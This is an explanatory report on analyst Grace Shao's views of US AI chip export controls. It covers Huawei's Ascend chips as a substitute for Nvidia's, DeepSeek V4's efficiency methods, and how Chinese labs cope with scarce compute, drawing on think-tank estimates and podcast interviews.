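# Grace Shao on US chip export controls and Chinese AI compute constraints

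## Who is Grace Shao, and which chip controls are at issue?

Grace Shao is an independent analyst who writes about the business of artificial intelligence (AI) in China and the rest of Asia, mainly in a newsletter called AI Proem. Since October 2022, the United States has required companies to get a licence, which it often refuses, to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of those chips. These export controls affect much of what Shao covers, from the AI chips of the Chinese electronics company Huawei to how Chinese laboratories ration their compute, meaning the processing power available to build and run AI models.

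### Career, readers and income

Shao began as a reporter covering Asian technology for international outlets including Fortune, the Financial Times and CNBC, then worked or consulted for technology companies including Alibaba, PayPal, Kuaishou and Lenovo. *In the News*, Shao's page of press clippings, reproduces a TIME article that describes Shao as a former Alibaba manager. Journalists in those clippings ask Shao about open-source models, ByteDance and electric cars, but none quotes Shao on chip controls. Shao's expertise is in companies and markets. Shao does not claim an engineer's knowledge, and in the podcast episode *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China’s AI Labs* thanks the guest for helping "non-technical people like myself".

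Shao says AI Proem has more than ten thousand followers, most of them in American technology, media and finance. Shao says its readers include people at Tencent, Meta, Google, Nvidia and Alibaba, as well as policy analysts, venture capitalists and journalists. The *AI Proem* page on Reletter, a newsletter directory, listed 198 issues by late 2026 and names three other writers, so a given post may not be Shao's own work.

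The newsletter accepts sponsors. Paying subscribers can book calls with Shao, hedge funds and banks sometimes pay for longer sessions, and Shao has spoken at investor conferences that JP Morgan, UBS and Société Générale held in Hong Kong and Singapore. Tencent has also invited Shao to speak, and in autumn 2026 Shao moderated a panel at a Tencent conference in Shenzhen. Shao says the newsletter's editorial side is "completely independent". Nothing in the public record contradicts that, but several of these companies have money at stake in the controls. The controls reduce Nvidia's sales. Alibaba and Tencent design their own chips but would buy more from Nvidia if they could. These connections also give Shao access. Some of the more interesting claims in AI Proem rest on conversations with unnamed people at Chinese laboratories, which outsiders cannot check.

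### What Shao has published on chips

Shao's relevant writing starts in late 2024 with long AI Proem articles on Alibaba and on Huawei. A post on DeepSeek V3 followed in January 2025. DeepSeek is a Hangzhou laboratory that releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. V3 drew attention because DeepSeek built it with comparatively little compute. Shao also gave several interviews in 2025.

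The most substantial pieces date from spring 2026, after DeepSeek released V4, a model it had adapted to run on Huawei's chips. AI Proem's *Part 1* is about how Chinese laboratories share research when compute is scarce, and *Part 2* is about the consequences for Huawei and Nvidia. Shao certainly wrote *Part 1*, because Shao calls it "a piece I wrote" in the Lambert episode.

Shao's podcast was called Differentiated Understanding until June 2026, when she announced its new name in *AI Proem Podcast*. Two episodes are relevant here. The first, Differentiated Understanding's *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China’s AI Labs*, came out on 19 May 2026. Lambert builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, and had just toured the main Chinese laboratories. The second, AI Proem's *Paul Triolo on Chinese labs makings chips, SMIC, Huawei*, came out in mid-2026, shortly before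 that year's World AI Conference in China. Triolo is a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group and a long-standing critic of the controls. The guest does most of the talking in both episodes, and when Shao agrees with a guest, she usually does so in a sentence or two.

Software produced the published transcripts, and AI Proem labels them "for reference only". The Triolo transcript misspells the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix as "SK Heino" and the Chinese chip company Moore Threads as "More Threads". The general meaning is clear enough, but details of the wording may be transcription errors.

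AI Proem appears to have no post devoted to the H20 or the H200, the two Nvidia chips that Washington and Beijing have argued over most. Readers have to piece together Shao's view of the controls from articles about models and companies. The Triolo episode covers chipmaking equipment at some length, but the detail comes from Triolo.

### Training, inference, CUDA and memory

The kind of AI model behind ChatGPT is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. A developer runs enormous amounts of text through thousands of linked chips, often for weeks, and adjusts the parameters until the model predicts well. Inference is the computation the finished model uses to answer users.

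Training and inference make different demands on hardware. In training, the chips must constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between them and the reliability of the whole cluster matter. AI Proem describes this as the part of Nvidia's business that is hardest to replace. Inference needs far fewer chips for each job, and the speed and cost of serving each request matter most. A chip that is poor for training can therefore be quite good for inference, which has complicated the controls more than once.

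CUDA is Nvidia's software platform for programming its chips. Developers usually write models in a higher-level framework such as PyTorch, and CUDA supplies the tools and libraries that make their code run efficiently on the chip. Huawei's counterpart for its Ascend AI chips is CANN. According to ChinaTalk's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?*, CANN sits at the same level of the software as CUDA, and Huawei pairs it with MindSpore, its alternative to PyTorch. Moving a model from one platform to the other means rewriting and retuning the low-level code, slow work that most developers would rather avoid.

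High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is fast memory packaged with the processor. A chip running a language model must fetch parameters from memory for every fragment of text it produces, so memory speed often limits how fast it can work. The US first restricted sales of Nvidia's H100 chip to China in October 2022, and the H20 is a weakened relative made for the Chinese market. According to ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*, the H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and can read 3.4 terabytes a second, while the H20 has 96 gigabytes and can read 4.0 terabytes a second. If a model fills 80 gigabytes and the chip must read all of it for each fragment, one pass takes about 24 milliseconds on the H100 and 20 on the H20. Real systems serve many users at once, which makes the H100's greater processing power more important, but the example shows why the H20 was worth buying. HBM is also scarce in China, and the research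 group Epoch AI considers it the main bottleneck in Huawei's chip production.

The controls on equipment mostly concern lithography, the step in which a machine uses light to project circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. China's leading contract chipmaker, SMIC, makes the Ascend chips without them. Triolo says in the AI Proem episode that SMIC had ordered one, but the Dutch government withdrew the licence under American pressure, and SMIC has since pushed older deep-ultraviolet machines to their limits.

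### The controls up to 2024

The US first restricted individual companies. In 2019 the first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List, a list of foreign companies that American exporters need a licence to supply. A year later it extended the restriction to foreign factories that use American technology to make chips for Huawei. After that, Huawei could no longer have its chips made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer it had relied on.

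The rules of October 2022 applied to China as a whole. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, describes the rules and what followed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes the rules, required licences for advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded with versions for China that fell just under the limits. For the A800, for instance, it cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek used the similar H800 for its language model.

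In October 2023 BIS closed that gap with new limits based on a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, which is processing power relative to chip size. It also added detail to the equipment rules. The US had also negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their equipment controls with its own. Within weeks Nvidia announced the H20, which had much less processing power than the H100 but, as the figures above show, kept its memory. The new limits restricted processing power, which mattered most for training, just as inference was becoming a larger share of the work.

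In December 2024, BIS restricted the sale of HBM to all of China, including by South Korean producers. By then Huawei had built up a stockpile from those producers, according to Triolo. The Congressional Research Service describes a general problem in which BIS takes time to write a rule, companies see it coming, and Chinese buyers stock up.

### The H20, the H200 and Beijing's refusal

In April 2025 the second Trump administration required a licence for the H20 chip, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. In July the administration said it would grant licences after all, and in August it approved sales on condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds.

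Chinese officials then raised security concerns about the H20 and told companies not to buy it, and Nvidia stopped making it, according to *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank. The Congressional Research Service reports that in September 2025 the Chinese government effectively blacklisted a second Nvidia chip designed for China, and that China's market regulator announced that Nvidia had broken antimonopoly law. MERICS, a German research institute on China, describes energy subsidies that encourage data centres to use Chinese chips, which consume more power for the same work.

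The H200 is a much stronger chip than the H20, though weaker than Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell. Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* reports that the US approved H200 exports to China on 8 December 2025 in return for 25% of the revenue. The Chinese foreign ministry replied the next day in two sentences, printed in full in ChinaTalk's *H200s Sale*, that committed Beijing to nothing. Under the formal American rule, BIS considers each application separately and grants a licence only if the chip is readily available in the US, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*. Exports may not exceed half of sales to American customers, a cap that IAPS's think-tank brief *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* puts at about 890,000 chips.

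The cap has had no practical effect so far. American regulators cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but Brookings reports that by mid-May 2026 Nvidia had not sold one to a Chinese company, because the Chinese authorities would not allow it. Brookings's explanations include that officials want demand to go to Chinese chipmakers, much as they kept Visa and MasterCard out for years while a domestic card network grew, and that they learned from the H20 episode not to build on a product that Washington may withdraw. The Chinese government has said little, so these explanations are inferred from its conduct, but they fit the order of events.

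### Chips outside China, and the position in December 2026

Chinese technology companies had meanwhile turned to data centres abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. They could own chips there through a subsidiary or rent time on someone else's, and American law treated the two differently.

Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reports that under guidance BIS issued on 31 May 2026, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in mainland China or Macau, or with a parent there, wherever it operates. China's commerce ministry protested, but trade lawyers told Liu that the guidance mostly clarified existing rules. Brookings read it as an attempt to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres, but on Liu's description they still could, because a Singaporean or Malaysian company could buy the chips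 and lease them to a Chinese customer.

The rule of 16 November 2026 targets leasing. Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that suppliers now need a licence for any data centre worldwide that exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance and serves companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. An H100 scores roughly 16,000 on that measure, so the threshold is about 750 of these chips, a small installation for companies that train leading models. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

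A second part of the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will be passed on. Companies with headquarters in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in its last days and the government never enforced.

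As of early December 2026, the US restricts sales to China of HBM, advanced chipmaking equipment and any AI chip stronger than the H200. It licenses H200 sales case by case, but at last report Beijing had closed the Chinese market to that chip. The rules on renting chips are still changing. The November rule takes effect when it appears in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, and Stan reports that data centres already serving Chinese customers then have 90 days to obtain a licence. That deadline cannot fall before mid-February 2027.

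## Can Huawei replace Nvidia in China, in Shao's view?

Shao thinks Huawei may become the standard supplier of chips for inference in China, but sees no proof that it can replace Nvidia for training the most advanced models. She argues this in AI Proem's *Part 2*, which followed DeepSeek's release of V4 on 24 April 2026. The article is mainly about software, developers and customers, and barely covers how many chips Huawei can make, which outside estimates suggest is the tighter limit.

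### A serious workload for Ascend

V4 comes in two sizes, Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and Flash with 284 billion. According to Shao, DeepSeek gave early access to Huawei and other Chinese companies, but not to American chipmakers, so that they could tune their products for V4. Huawei announced within hours of the release that V4 ran on its clusters of Ascend 950 chips. Shao considers V4 the best "reference workload" Huawei has had, meaning a demanding real program that engineers can use to tune chips and software.

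Huawei had nothing comparable in December 2024, when Shao published her long article on the company. Much of the public evidence about its chips then came from phones. That month Fortune (2024) quoted an analyst at TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, who judged that the processor in Huawei's new Mate 70 would be slower and use more power than a TSMC design from 2019. In *Part 2*, Shao describes the case for CANN before V4 as mostly strategic. The government and Huawei wanted an alternative to CUDA, and Chinese customers knew they needed one, but developers had little practical reason to work on CANN until V4 gave them one.

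Shao expects a learning loop to follow:

1. DeepSeek adapts a model to Ascend.
2. That work exposes faults and slow spots in CANN, and Huawei's engineers fix them.
3. Cloud companies that host the model learn to run Ascend clusters, and their business customers become more comfortable with them.
4. DeepSeek and other laboratories design their next models with Ascend in mind, so the next adaptation takes less work.

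There is good evidence for the first step. Chow and Chen of the South China Morning Post report that Huawei engineers explained the adaptation in a livestream on release day. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, also found launch-day inference support in Huawei's documentation. This was harder than it sounds, since Nvidia's and AMD's own inference software handled V4 badly at first. Still, launch-day support shows only that a model runs, not how fast or cheaply. Huawei also announced support for the 950DT, a version of the chip that it did not plan to ship until the last quarter of 2026.

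TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that several other Chinese chipmakers had V4 running on the first day, which only Nvidia had managed with earlier models. This supports Shao's larger point about a Chinese alternative to Nvidia, but makes Huawei's place as the single domestic standard less certain.

Shao also relies on what she calls the "market read" that DeepSeek held V4 back for almost three months to rework inference for Huawei's chips. She takes this as a sign that DeepSeek cared more about the Chinese ecosystem than about launching quickly, and adds that most other Chinese laboratories could not have waited that long. The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), does not mention a delay, and it describes serious instability during training, which could also have delayed the release.

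The fourth step is largely a prediction, though DeepSeek has started giving advice to chip designers. It calculates that for V4-Pro a chip needs one gigabyte per second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion operations per second, and that faster links beyond that ratio help little. By Epoch AI's figures, an Ascend 950 in the 8,192-chip system that Huawei planned to ship in late 2026 will have roughly one gigabyte per second for every trillion operations per second, about six times what V4-Pro needs. Distant chips in that system will not always get the full speed, but the comparison suggests Huawei's links are adequate for this model and the chips themselves are the weaker part.

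Epoch AI describes almost the same loop and considers it possible. Chinese labs have a strong incentive to work close to the hardware, and because they publish so much, they may share more with Huawei than American labs do with Nvidia. But Epoch AI thinks the process has barely begun and that CANN is still years behind CUDA.

### What counts as good enough

Shao argues that a Chinese buyer needs to know whether Ascend is "good enough for this workload", which she thinks could be a much lower bar than being better than Nvidia. A company that runs a customer-service assistant cares about response time, reliability and the cost of each task. If an Ascend cluster is acceptable on those measures, a faster chip that the company cannot buy makes little difference.

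Whether Huawei can replace Nvidia depends partly on the stage of inference. During prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During decode, it produces the answer one fragment at a time, and memory speed is usually the limit. Huawei has split the Ascend 950 into a version for each stage. The 950PR, for prefill, reads 1.6 terabytes a second from memory, and the 950DT, for decode, reads 4.0.

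One pass through a model that fills 80 gigabytes takes about 50 milliseconds on the 950PR and 20 on the 950DT, compared with 24 on Nvidia's H100. By this measure, the 950DT is a good chip for decode. But Epoch AI puts its arithmetic performance at about half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, DeepSeek researchers found that the previous Ascend chip, the 910C, performed 60% as well as an H100.

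Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300, a current-generation Blackwell chip, about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT, but the same memory speed per dollar. The 950DT price is a guess, and the comparison leaves out electricity and software, but it shows why "good enough" is more realistic for inference than for training.

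### Why developers still prefer CUDA

Shao does not claim that CANN is close to CUDA. Nvidia spent more than a decade building libraries, documentation and tools that developers have learned to trust. In the AI Proem episode with Paul Triolo, Shao says she has heard from developers in China that "if they had a choice, they wouldn't really leave CUDA". Those without a choice learn CANN reluctantly. She calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because CANN improves as more developers use it, but developers would rather wait until it has improved.

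Triolo heard similar complaints at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai from companies that host AI services. They told him privately that they had been instructed to use Huawei hardware and could not offer the same quality on it. Triolo thinks the gap has narrowed since. These accounts come from private conversations, but they are consistent with each other and with Epoch AI's observation that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

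Earlier Ascend chips were part of the difficulty because they required programmers to write instructions that each act on a whole block of data. This style is hard to use and incompatible with code for Nvidia's chips. The Ascend 950 also supports the style Nvidia built CUDA on, in which a programmer describes the work of one small thread and the chip runs many threads together. Huawei has published many of CANN's components and is connecting Ascend to PyTorch and other common tools. According to ChinaTalk, it is also investing in ONNX, an open file format that lets a model trained on other hardware run efficiently on Ascend. This is useful in China, where companies train models on Nvidia chips and serve users on Huawei's.

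Triolo is encouraged by HarmonyOS, the phone operating system Huawei built after the US cut off its access to Google's services, because it taught Huawei how to attract developers to a new platform. Shao objects in the same episode that Harmony works well enough on Huawei's own devices but is nowhere close to dominant. Consistent with this, she expects CANN to gain ground inside China but does not treat the loss of Chinese inference business as a threat to Nvidia's lead in training elsewhere.

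The low bar also depends on policy. Chinese buyers accept Ascend because Washington restricts the best Nvidia chips and Beijing discourages purchases of the rest. McGuire notes that Huawei's published plans include no chip more powerful than the H200 until the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027. If the Chinese government let companies buy H200s freely, many would probably do so, and Huawei's software would get less of the use that is supposed to improve it.

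### What did DeepSeek train V4 on?

Shao writes that DeepSeek did not disclose whether it trained V4 on Nvidia or Huawei chips. Fortune (2026) reported on V4's release day that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors. If Fortune were right, Shao's distinction between training and inference would look too cautious.

DeepSeek's technical report supports Shao. Its main text describes the training data, settings and remedies for instability in detail but does not name the chips. It mentions Ascend once, in a passage about a method for spreading a model across many chips so that they calculate and communicate at the same time. In DeepSeek's tests on Nvidia and Ascend hardware, the method made general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast. The version DeepSeek published runs on CUDA. DeepSeek also checked other parts of its code bit for bit against hand-written CUDA programs. These details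 suggest but do not prove that DeepSeek did most of the training on Nvidia chips.

Fortune's sentence is most likely based on a narrower statement by Huawei. According to the Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which relays a Reuters report, Huawei said its chips were used for part of the training of Flash, the smaller model. DeepSeek did not specify whether it had also used Nvidia chips. Shao gives the same account. Huawei has not made clear which part it meant, which matters because pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of fragments of text, takes far more computation than the fine-tuning that follows.

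Later work shows that Ascend can handle the fine-tuning. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) fine-tuned all of V4-Flash's parameters on 128 Ascend 910C chips for 800 steps without a numerical failure. Each step used 128 samples of up to 8,192 tokens, so the run covered at most 840 million tokens. DeepSeek pre-trained Flash on 32 trillion, about 38,000 times as many. Stability over 800 steps on a small cluster is weak evidence about whether tens of thousands of chips would stay stable for weeks.

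The best-known attempt at something larger failed. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

One remark in the podcast hints that Shao's line between training and inference may already be shifting. Triolo mentions that the delivery company Meituan has a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Ascend chips, but the transcript is garbled and leaves unclear whether Meituan trained the model on them or only runs it there. If Meituan did train it on them, Huawei is further along than *Part 2* allows. Triolo expects Chinese companies to use Huawei more for inference and Nvidia for some of their training, partly on chips they rent abroad. The American rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres would make renting those chips harder and give laboratories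 more reason to try training on Ascend.

### Why SMIC struggles to make Ascend chips

All of this assumes that customers can get Ascend chips, which the equipment controls make difficult. SMIC's deep-ultraviolet machines cannot print the finest patterns in one exposure, so SMIC has to split each pattern across several exposures and line them up precisely. The extra exposures slow production and add opportunities for error. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production still reaches only 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia's next generation uses.

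Large chips are more likely to contain defects. If defects are spread evenly over a silicon wafer, the share of working dies (the pieces cut from the wafer) is roughly e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. In Epoch AI's example, a defect density that gives a 137-square-millimetre phone chip a yield of 70% would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. At the same defect density, the formula gives yields of about 18% for the 910C's dies and 35% for the 950's, which helps explain why Huawei made the newer dies smaller.

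The true yields are uncertain. Triolo says SMIC's yield on phone chips is above 90%, and the formula converts a 90% yield on those chips to about 74% for a 950 die. SemiAnalysis describes SMIC's yields on Ascend chips as poor and reports that SMIC gave them only a small share of its advanced capacity because phone processors made better business sense.

Huawei also has more competition for that capacity than it used to. Triolo says start-ups such as Biren and Moore Threads, as well as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, want SMIC to make their AI chips. He heard in China that SMIC had cut one start-up's allocation after a larger company offered more money. He expects SMIC to add a lot of capacity, perhaps doubling it within six months of the mid-2026 interview. If it does, memory becomes the more pressing problem.

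### The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, before the American ban took effect, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei. It expects Huawei to use these up in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, had only begun to mass-produce HBM at the start of 2026.

Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production shows how much depends on this. It expects about 1.5 million Ascend chips. Half would be 950PRs, which probably use a slower, more plentiful kind of memory. Another 430,000 would be 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM. The remaining 320,000 would be 950DTs, 240,000 with Chinese HBM and 80,000 with smuggled HBM. The smuggling figures are speculative, since Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

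The chip that looks best for decode is also the one Huawei can make the fewest of. The 950PR can take over prefill, but a complete inference service needs both prefill and decode.

### Are there enough chips?

In December 2025, McGuire, a fellow at the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), compared Huawei's output with Nvidia's in an article that argues for keeping the export controls. Epoch AI published its comparison in 2026.

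| | McGuire, December 2025 | Epoch AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei AI chips, 2025 | 400,000 (high case: 800,000) | 800,000 |
| Huawei AI chips, 2026 | 1 million (high case: 2 million) | 1.5 million |
| Nvidia AI chips, 2026 | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, 2026 | Under 3% (high case: 4%) | Under 4% (upper bound: 6%) |
| Later years | 1% in 2027 (high case: 2%) | About 1% through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM |

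McGuire assumes that Nvidia's production grows by half each year and that Huawei's 2026 output is split evenly between the 910C and the 950. His main case for 2025 now looks low. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's shipments that year at 805,000, close to Epoch AI's figure and to the high case that McGuire considered very aggressive. But doubling the number of chips changes the result by only a percentage point or two, because each Nvidia chip is so much more powerful. Epoch AI estimates that the B300 is nearly 7 times as powerful as the Ascend 950 on paper, and expects Nvidia's lead to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027, almost the same as McGuire's figure for that year.

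The two estimates are not fully independent, because both rely on the companies' published plans and on SemiAnalysis for some of their figures on Huawei's supply. They also measure theoretical computing power, which probably overstates Huawei's position because its software leaves more of the hardware idle than Nvidia's does.

Shao's claim concerns inference inside China, so Nvidia's worldwide output is a harsh standard for it. Epoch AI's figure for 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 H100s. The American cap would allow Nvidia to sell China almost exactly that many H200s, which have about the same processing power as H100s. Measured by memory speed, which matters more for decode, Epoch AI's mix of Ascend chips is equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. That is enough to run popular models for many users, and state-owned companies and other favoured customers could move much of their inference to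 Ascend.

Huawei's chips can be good enough for many individual workloads, but Huawei probably can't supply the whole market. Customers are already outbidding one another for SMIC's capacity, and McGuire expects Chinese demand to grow faster than production. Every Ascend chip that a laboratory uses for training is also unavailable for inference.

Better software could get more output from each chip. Epoch AI cites a test in which changing only the inference software let an Nvidia system produce nearly five times as much text per chip. Nobody has shown a gain that large on Ascend, but if Shao's learning loop delivered even part of it, Huawei could serve many more users without making more chips.

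## How do Chinese labs cope with scarce compute, in Shao's account?

Shao thinks Chinese labs cope partly by sharing research. In AI Proem's *Part 1*, she argues that DeepSeek works out how to build and run models cheaply and publishes much of what it learns, which lets its rivals use their own chips and staff for what they do best. Nathan Lambert, her podcast guest, saw much less sharing when he visited the labs. The labs also rent Nvidia chips wherever they can find them, a practice *Part 1* barely covers.

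### Rivals as one "mega-lab"

Shao compares the Chinese companies to departments of one large lab. DeepSeek works on model design, efficiency and adapting models to Huawei's chips. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, focuses on coding and business customers. Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, works on long texts and on agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. MiniMax specialises in voice, video and cheap inference, while Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have the cloud services and apps that reach users. Shao stresses that the companies still compete for customers, staff and money.

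By Shao's estimate, Chinese laboratories have about a tenth of the staff of their leading American counterparts, as well as fewer chips and less capital, so they can't all repeat the same basic experiments. When DeepSeek releases a model, the others can study its design, measure how it behaves and copy what works. People at Chinese laboratories told Shao that they were moving effort towards coding, agents and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while they waited for DeepSeek to publish more of the lower-level work. Shao doesn't name these sources, but Trivium China (2026), a research firm, reached a similar view three days after the release of DeepSeek's V4, describing DeepSeek's open research as a playbook for other laboratories with the same shortage.

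Shao accepts that the transfer is incomplete, since rivals do not necessarily get DeepSeek's full training recipe, its mix of data or the finely tuned code that serves the model to users. She says only that China may get more research out of each unit of compute than the US, where Anthropic's work on Amazon's chips, for example, does not help OpenAI. She does not claim that the Chinese system is better, and *Part 1* offers no measurement of the difference in research per unit of compute.

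V4 also hurt DeepSeek's rivals. DeepSeek took 75% off the price of V4-Pro until the end of May 2026 and cut its charge for text it had already processed by 90%. Other labs had been raising prices, some to turn away users they could not serve. Shao expects the pressure on prices to ease as these labs adopt DeepSeek's methods and lower their own costs. She thinks they can still make money from open models, because most customers would rather pay a company to run such large models than do it themselves.

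According to Shao, DeepSeek can play this role because the hedge fund High-Flyer backs it and it doesn't need to make money quickly. But this was changing by August, when, as Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports, DeepSeek had raised about 50 billion yuan from outside investors, was seeking as much again and was preparing to list its shares. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* also suggests that the company was late to recognize the importance of revenue. Outside shareholders may not want DeepSeek to give its best engineering to competitors, but DeepSeek still released its next model, V4.1-Flash, in September with open weights and a detailed technical report.

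### How V4 saves compute and memory

A language model reads and writes text in fragments called tokens. To produce a new token, it uses the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. It stores a set of numbers for each earlier token in memory, in the key-value cache, to avoid recalculating them every time. In an ordinary design, both the cache and the arithmetic for each new token grow with the length of the text, so an agent that reads a whole code base needs a lot of memory and computation.

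V4 shortens the record that the model has to consult. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, two methods alternate through most of the model's layers:

- Compressed sparse attention merges every 4 tokens into one cache entry. A quick, low-precision calculation scores the entries, and V4-Pro then reads only the best 1,024.
- Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries.

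For a text of one million tokens, a sparse layer stores about 250,000 entries and reads 1,024 of them, while a heavily compressed layer stores about 7,800 and reads all of them. Both types also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed so that the model does not lose their exact wording.

DeepSeek compares the result with V3.2, its previous model, which was already fairly efficient:

| Model | Parameters | Parameters used per token | Arithmetic per token, at one million tokens | Cache for one million tokens |
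|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 100% | about 50 GB |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 27% | about 5 GB |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 10% | about 3.6 GB |

The percentages are DeepSeek's own estimates. The cache sizes are calculated from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which reports that V4.1-Flash's main cache takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's. V4-Flash therefore needs roughly 3.6 gigabytes for a million tokens. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Flash's cache is 7% the size of V3.2's, and that V4-Pro's is 10%.

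These savings apply to very long texts. With a short question, attention takes little compute, and most of the arithmetic comes from the parameters the model uses. V4-Pro uses about a third more parameters than V3.2, so it probably needs more compute to answer a short question.

### How much more can a fixed cluster serve?

Suppose a cluster running V3.2 uses all its processing power to produce 1,000 tokens a second for users with million-token texts. V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token, so the same cluster could produce about 3,700 tokens a second (1,000 ÷ 0.27).

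Reducing a model's arithmetic doesn't let a cluster serve more users if its memory is already full. Suppose the cluster has 1,000 gigabytes free for caches after loading the model, and each user receives 50 tokens a second. With V3.2, 20 users fill the memory, and generating their combined 1,000 tokens a second also uses all the processing power. If V4-Pro had reduced only the arithmetic, the cluster would still have room for just 20 users. But V4-Pro's cache is also a tenth the size, so 200 users fit in memory. The cluster has enough processing power to serve 74 of them, at a combined 3,700 tokens a second.

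Those 74 users need about 370 gigabytes of cache. If less memory than that is free, memory becomes the limit again. This could easily happen on a small cluster, because V4-Pro's parameters take up at least 800 gigabytes even at half a byte each, enough to fill ten H100s before any cache is stored.

Agents cause the same problem on larger clusters. An agent often has to wait for a program to run or a web page to load, and its cache takes up memory in the meantime. If 200 agents fill the memory and each averages only 10 tokens a second, together they produce 2,000 tokens a second, little more than half of what the processors could produce. The operator can move idle caches to slower memory or to disk, but has to move them back when the agents resume.

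DeepSeek worked on this in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. Besides the smaller cache, the model sends most of a prompt through only half of its layers, so it uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. Saving memory is especially valuable in China, where HBM is scarce.

### Why efficiency need not end a shortage

Shao was already interested in efficiency in January 2025, well before V4, when she wrote about DeepSeek V3. A month later she said that demand for inference could grow enormously. Cheaper models can contribute to that growth. If each token takes 27% of the compute it used to and customers use five times as many tokens, the lab needs 35% more compute.

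Shao's view of the large technology companies makes this kind of growth plausible. Alibaba does not depend on selling tokens. *Part 1* argues that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can use cheap models to improve shopping, advertising, payments, games and office software. As models get cheaper, the companies find more profitable uses for them.

Laboratories can also use the compute they save for larger models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has more than twice as many parameters as V3.2, and Huxiu puts Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, at around three trillion parameters. American laboratories can read DeepSeek's reports too, so its published methods do not by themselves reduce the American advantage in compute.

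### Lambert's objections

When Shao put her argument to Lambert in May 2026, he agreed that the labs specialise but thought businesses normally do this as they grow. He doubted that the other labs build on DeepSeek. If they did, they would download its model and do only the post-training, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks. Instead, they spend heavily on pre-training their own models.

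Lambert had also heard that DeepSeek's methods do not always work for other labs. Each lab designs a model around its own chips, data and plans for serving users, so a technique that helps DeepSeek may not help Moonshot. Some researchers told him that V4 looked more complex than necessary. DeepSeek partly agrees. *DeepSeek-V4* calls the design "relatively complex" and says the company kept many tested components to reduce risk. Five months later, V4.1-Flash dropped heavily compressed attention, though it added several new components.

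His third objection was about the size of the clusters. One laboratory told the visitors how long its pre-training run had lasted, and Lambert said his "jaw dropped". He did not give the figure, but said most American companies avoid runs longer than a few months. A run that takes two months on 20,000 chips would take eight on 5,000, if both clusters worked equally well. An eight-month run commits a laboratory's best chips to one design, and a failure could threaten the company. Shared research may help the laboratory choose a better design, but it still has to pay for the run.

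Shao did not really dispute these points. She replied that DeepSeek had become secretive and seemed to be turning into "the next Huawei", tied closely to the state whether it wanted to be or not. It might therefore be tacitly expected to help the rest of the industry. Lambert did not think state backing would solve the coordination problem. Labs copy open code, adapt it privately and seldom share their improvements. He thought China would save a lot of compute if DeepSeek released its training code and everyone else adopted it, but that the companies were too competitive to do this. Shao agreed that the market was cutthroat.

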